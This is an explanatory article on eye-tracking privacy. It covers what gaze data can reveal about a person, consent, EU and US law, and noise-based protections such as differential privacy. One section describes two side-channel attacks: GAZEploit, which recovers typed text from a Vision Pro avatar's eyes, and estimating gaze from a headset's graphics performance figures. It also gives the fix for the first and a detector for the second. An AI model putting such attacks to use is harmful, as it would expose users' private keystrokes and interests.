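Several smart glasses lack eye tracking. Moor Insights & Strategy's *Snap SPECS* (2026) reports that the glasses Snap launched in June don't have it. Meta's Orion prototype had an eye tracker, but SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the Ray-Ban Display, which Meta later sold, lacked some of Orion's features. Meta's upcoming VR Glasses respond to hand and eye movements, which Bell (2026), in *Meta VR Glasses hands-on*, found much better than using a controller. They go on sale in spring 2027 for $1,299.99, according to *Meta Connect 2026* (2026).

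Eye tracking with a webcam needs no special hardware, as the study of chatbot users showed. It is less precise than tracking with a headset, but the headset makers' rules don't apply to it. Once a user gives a website permission to use the camera, the site's software can estimate gaze from the image of the user's face. Someone who turned on her camera for a job interview might not realise that she had also allowed eye tracking. *Automatic Gaze Analysis* (2021), a survey of such software, describes growing use in gaming, marketing, driver safety and healthcare.

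### Which inferences hold up

*What Does Your Gaze Reveal About You?* (Kröger, Lutz and Müller, 2020) reviews the research and concludes that eye-tracking data may contain information about a person's identity, age, gender, ethnicity, weight, personality, drug use, emotions, skills, fears, interests, sexual preferences, and mental and physical illnesses. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

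The evidence is strongest that gaze can reveal identity. People differ in how their eyes jump and settle, and software can learn these differences. *A privacy-preserving approach to streaming eye-tracking data* (2021) reports matching people to their earlier recordings up to 85% of the time as they looked around virtual scenes. *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default* (Vimalkanth and Mitra, 2026) cites more recent research that also identified people from their eye movements alone. Such software doesn't need to know what people were looking at, so it could link an unnamed gaze record to a named one, or someone's work account to their private one. Success rates depend on how many people the software has to choose between, so a rate of 85% in a small group wouldn't necessarily hold across a city.

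Most other inferences require knowing what was in front of the person, and an app has this information because it controls the display. The 2021 paper describes findings that anxious people watch for threats, that depressed people look at positive images for less time, and that autistic people tend to look less at faces. These are average differences between groups, and the dot-probe task has shown that such averages are of little use for judging one person.

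Even a fairly good test would often be wrong about a rare condition. If 5% of an app's users have a condition, and a gaze test is right about 80% of those who have it and 80% of those who don't, the chance that someone it flags has the condition is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.2} \approx 17\%$$

The evidence on personality is weaker still. In *Eye movements during everyday behavior predict personality traits*, Hoppe, Loetscher and colleagues (2018) had 42 people wear eye trackers while running an errand on a university campus. A program then classified each person as low, medium or high on several traits. It scored between 40% and 49% on four of the five main personality traits, where guessing would score 33%. These scores show a link between eye movements and personality, but an employer who relied on the program would misjudge most applicants.

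Researchers have also inferred sexual orientation from how much people's pupils widen at erotic images, and weight from how people look at pictures of food. Pupils also respond to brightness and mental effort, so results from a controlled laboratory may not hold for someone watching a film. A headset could correct for the brightness of its own display, but it couldn't distinguish an arousing scene from one that was frightening or hard to follow. Researchers have estimated people's race from the race of the faces they tend to look at, but that tendency could equally reflect whom they grew up with.

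Maynard and colleagues report that researchers have inferred preferences and interests from fixations, and they warn that even infrequent recordings of gaze are enough to do this. They imagine an app that shows people various notices and finds that one person keeps looking at those about debt relief. The app infers that she has money troubles and targets her with loan advertisements. Maynard and colleagues did not test this kind of profiling, and the snack experiments give several other reasons for a long look, such as the notice's position. But the advertiser can make money even if most of its guesses are wrong, and the targeting harms people whether or not it guessed correctly about them.

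### Gaze that leaks by another route

During a video call, a Vision Pro wearer appears as a Persona, an avatar that copies her face and eye movements. In 2024, researchers demonstrated GAZEploit, an attack that uses the avatar's eye movements to recover text the wearer types by looking at the keys of a virtual keyboard. heise online's *Vision Pro* reports that the attack had not been used outside the laboratory. Apple fixed the problem in visionOS 1.3 by hiding the avatar whenever the wearer uses the virtual keyboard.

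The fix protects passwords, but for the rest of the call the avatar's eyes presumably still show roughly where the wearer is looking. An app with access to a Persona also receives a video feed of its movements, according to Apple's *Persona & Privacy*. Typing was easy to decode because each glance at the keyboard stood for one letter. Other glances are harder to interpret, though someone who had sent the wearer a document would have a good idea of what she was reading.

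Gaze can leak even without an avatar. Many headsets draw the area the wearer is looking at in full detail and the rest more roughly, so the graphics chip's workload depends on where the wearer looks. Maynard and colleagues showed that an app could estimate gaze from ordinary performance figures, without access to the eye tracker. Their average errors ranged from 1.1 to 4.4 degrees across two headsets and a desktop computer, compared with 2–3 degrees for a typical headset's own tracker. They didn't attack the Vision Pro, but argue that it meets the conditions for the attack. They also built a detector that reliably recognised the attack, so a headset maker could screen for it.

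### Why consent is harder than for a survey

A woman who doesn't want to discuss her debts can leave a survey question about them blank, but she has less control over her eyes, as *Privacy-Aware Eye Tracking Using Differential Privacy* (2018) and *REFLECTing SPERET* (2025) both point out. Students in a study by Le and colleagues kept looking at coloured circles even when doing so put them at a disadvantage. Even if the woman managed not to look at any notices about loans, an app could treat the avoidance as a sign of worry.

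People also can't review what they have disclosed through their gaze. In Tech Policy Press' *Where You Look Is Personal*, a privacy lawyer notices that their eyes have darted to the television and to other places they can't recall. Survey respondents can read their answers before submitting them, but few people could check a list of their glances from the past hour for mistakes.

Someone who lets a headset app track her eyes can't know everything she is agreeing to reveal. A survey shows her each question, but the app asks for access only once and can then test her reactions to any number of things without telling her, by showing pictures side by side. Her recordings may also reveal more as new methods of analysis are developed. If researchers found an early sign of a disease in eye movements next year, a company that had kept her recordings could look for it, even though neither she nor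 the company knew about it when she agreed.

Refusing eye tracking can also make a device harder to use. On the Quest Pro, someone who turns it off loses little more than her avatar's eye contact and some picture quality. On a device that she controls with her eyes, she may lose the main way of using it. Meta will sell controllers for its VR Glasses separately, so people who refuse eye tracking may have to pay extra for them.

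Asking more often, as Apple does for streaming, would give people more control over when an app follows their gaze, but not over what it infers. Asking about the inference itself would help more. Most people could understand and refuse a request such as "This app will estimate which topics worry you," though they would still have to trust the company to ask about every inference it makes.

### The law in Europe

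The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to gaze data about an identifiable person. A company needs a legal basis to collect such data and has to tell people why it is collecting them. Article 9 gives extra protection to data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. It gives the same protection to data about health, sex life and sexual orientation, and to biometric data that a company uses to identify someone. Companies usually need explicit consent to process any of these.

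Article 9 of the GDPR, which gives sensitive data extra protection, also covers inferences. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that publishing the name of someone's partner could count as processing sensitive data, because readers could deduce the person's sexual orientation from it. Article 9 should therefore cover gaze data that a company uses to infer religious or political values. It probably wouldn't cover gaze data used to infer that a patient values having a say in her treatment, unless a court counted that as a philosophical belief. Otherwise, she would have only the ordinary protection the GDPR gives all personal data.

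Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's definition of biometric data includes behavioural characteristics and, unlike the GDPR's, doesn't require that the data identify anyone, so gaze probably qualifies. But the ban applies to inferring emotions, not values. Under the European Commission's guidelines, for example, it doesn't cover software that tracks students' eyes during an online exam to catch cheating, because the software doesn't infer emotions.

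Another ban is more relevant to values and isn't limited to work and education. It prohibits systems that use biometric data to categorise individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. A program that used gaze to label someone a conservative would probably break this rule, but one that labelled them caring probably wouldn't. Yet Epstein and colleagues measured caring, security and tradition among the values of X's users, and the last two may be strong evidence of a person's politics.

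The AI Act also bans techniques that work below awareness and distort people's choices, if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The prompt that Pärnamets and colleagues timed to people's gaze seems to have worked below awareness, since nobody noticed it. But it shifted answers by only a few percentage points, so a regulator might struggle to show significant harm to any one person.

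UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, has the broadest text, a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology that its General Conference adopted on 12 November 2025. The recommendation covers recordings of the nervous system and other data that can be used to infer mental states, such as eye-tracking data. It therefore covers gaze used to infer values if valuing something counts as a mental state, which seems a natural reading. However, Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* notes that the recommendation isn't legally binding.

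### The law in the United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *U.S. Senators Propose "MIND Act" to Study and Recommend National Standards* (2025) explains. Alston & Bird's *Unlocking the MIND Act* (2025) lists four states that have passed protections for neural data: California, Colorado, Connecticut and Montana. All four laws concern measurements of the nervous system, and they mostly leave out the movements it produces, including the eye movements that a camera records.

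California's definition of neural data excludes anything a company infers from non-neural information. Montana's excludes the physical effects of neural activity and names pupil dilation as an example. Connecticut's covers only the central nervous system, and Colorado's applies only to data for identifying people. None of these definitions would cover gaze used to infer values. Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* (2026) describes many more bills, which still define neural data differently.

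California's general privacy law is more useful here than the state's rule on neural data. Under the general law, personal information includes any inference that a company draws to build a profile of someone's preferences, attitudes or psychological trends. A profile of a person's values would fit that description however the company obtained it. Californians can ask to see such inferences and tell companies not to sell them, but the law doesn't stop a company from making them.

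A proposed federal law, U.S. Congress' *Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act of 2025* (2025), or MIND Act, lists "eye-tracking patterns" among the data that can reveal cognitive, emotional or psychological states. It would give the Federal Trade Commission a year to study neural data and these related data and to recommend rules, including bans on certain uses even when people consent. The study's topics would range from hiring and insurance to recommendation systems that companies design to be addictive.

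S. 2925, which three senators introduced in September 2025, wouldn't itself restrict what companies do with gaze data. Its only direct prohibition applies to federal agencies and covers technology that collects neural data, not eye tracking on its own. PolicySoup's *S. 2925 (119th) Bill Overview* lists it as still in committee.

### Hiding the person but not her interests

Engineers can protect people where the law doesn't. Apple processes gaze data on the device, which doesn't make pressing buttons any less accurate but prevents apps such as Dasher from working. Other approaches give apps a degraded version of the data.

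The 2021 paper on streaming gaze tested adding random noise to the recordings and lowering their resolution in space and time. In the best case, the rate at which software identified people fell from 85% to 30%. The error in predicting where people would look rose by less than 1.5 degrees. *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios* (2025) describes similar research, in which lower resolution made people harder to identify.

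These methods mainly protect people's identities. On a screen 60 centimetres away, 1.5 degrees is about 1.6 centimetres, so an app could still detect which paragraph someone kept rereading. If she logged in under her own name, anonymising her eye movements achieves little, because the company already knows who she is and wants to know what interests her.

Cameras that record less have a similar weakness. A lensless eye tracker captures images that people can't recognise as eyes. Vimalkanth and Mitra tested whether these images still gave away the wearer's identity and concluded that removing the lens isn't enough to make a system private.

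*Differential Privacy for Eye-Tracking Data* (2019) shows that releasing only summaries of many people's gaze doesn't guarantee privacy either. Suppose a company reports that nine employees spent a total of 42 seconds looking at a notice about joining a union. A tenth employee then joins the study, and the company reports a new total of 60 seconds. Anyone who knows that she was the only addition can work out that she looked at the notice for 18 seconds.

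Differential privacy prevents this by adding carefully chosen noise. In one version, each person's device adds the noise before sending anything. For any two records $a$ and $b$ that she might have, and any output,

$$P(\text{output} \mid a) \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P(\text{output} \mid b)$$

The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the less anyone can learn about her from what the device sends. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, no output can be more than about 2.7 times as likely under one record as under another.

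A common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. If a device reports how long its owner looked at a paragraph, up to a maximum of 10 seconds, and $\varepsilon$ is 1, the noise has to have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{2} \times \frac{10}{1} \approx 14 \text{ seconds}$$

A look of 4 seconds could easily be reported as 20 seconds or as −6, so anyone reading the report would learn almost nothing about her. But in an average over 10,000 people, the standard error from the noise would be only 0.14 seconds, so a developer could still find out which paragraphs hold readers' attention in general.

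The guarantee weakens when a device reports the same thing repeatedly. If she reread the paragraph every day for 100 days and the device added fresh noise each time, averaging the reports would cut the error from 14 seconds to 1.4. Eye trackers have this problem within a single second, because they take many readings while the eye hardly moves. The 2025 paper on privacy concerns points out that standard methods are vulnerable when data are correlated in this way, and researchers have designed other methods that account for the correlation.

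Gaze data can still hold some information about a single person after noise is added, if the task is simple enough. *Privacy-Aware Eye Tracking Using Differential Privacy* tested 20 people who read in virtual reality. With noise added to their gaze data, software could no longer identify them or tell their gender, but it could still recognize quite well what kind of document they were reading. A person's values are much harder to infer, because the evidence is faint and the inference depends on exactly what she looked at and when.

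Strong noise therefore suits a developer training one chatbot on gaze data from thousands of readers, but not an assistant meant to learn what one patient cares about, because it would hide how she differs from everyone else. The assistant could instead keep her gaze data on her own phone, estimate her values there and show the estimate only to her. She could then correct it, but the developer wouldn't see her corrections and so couldn't find out how often the assistant was wrong.
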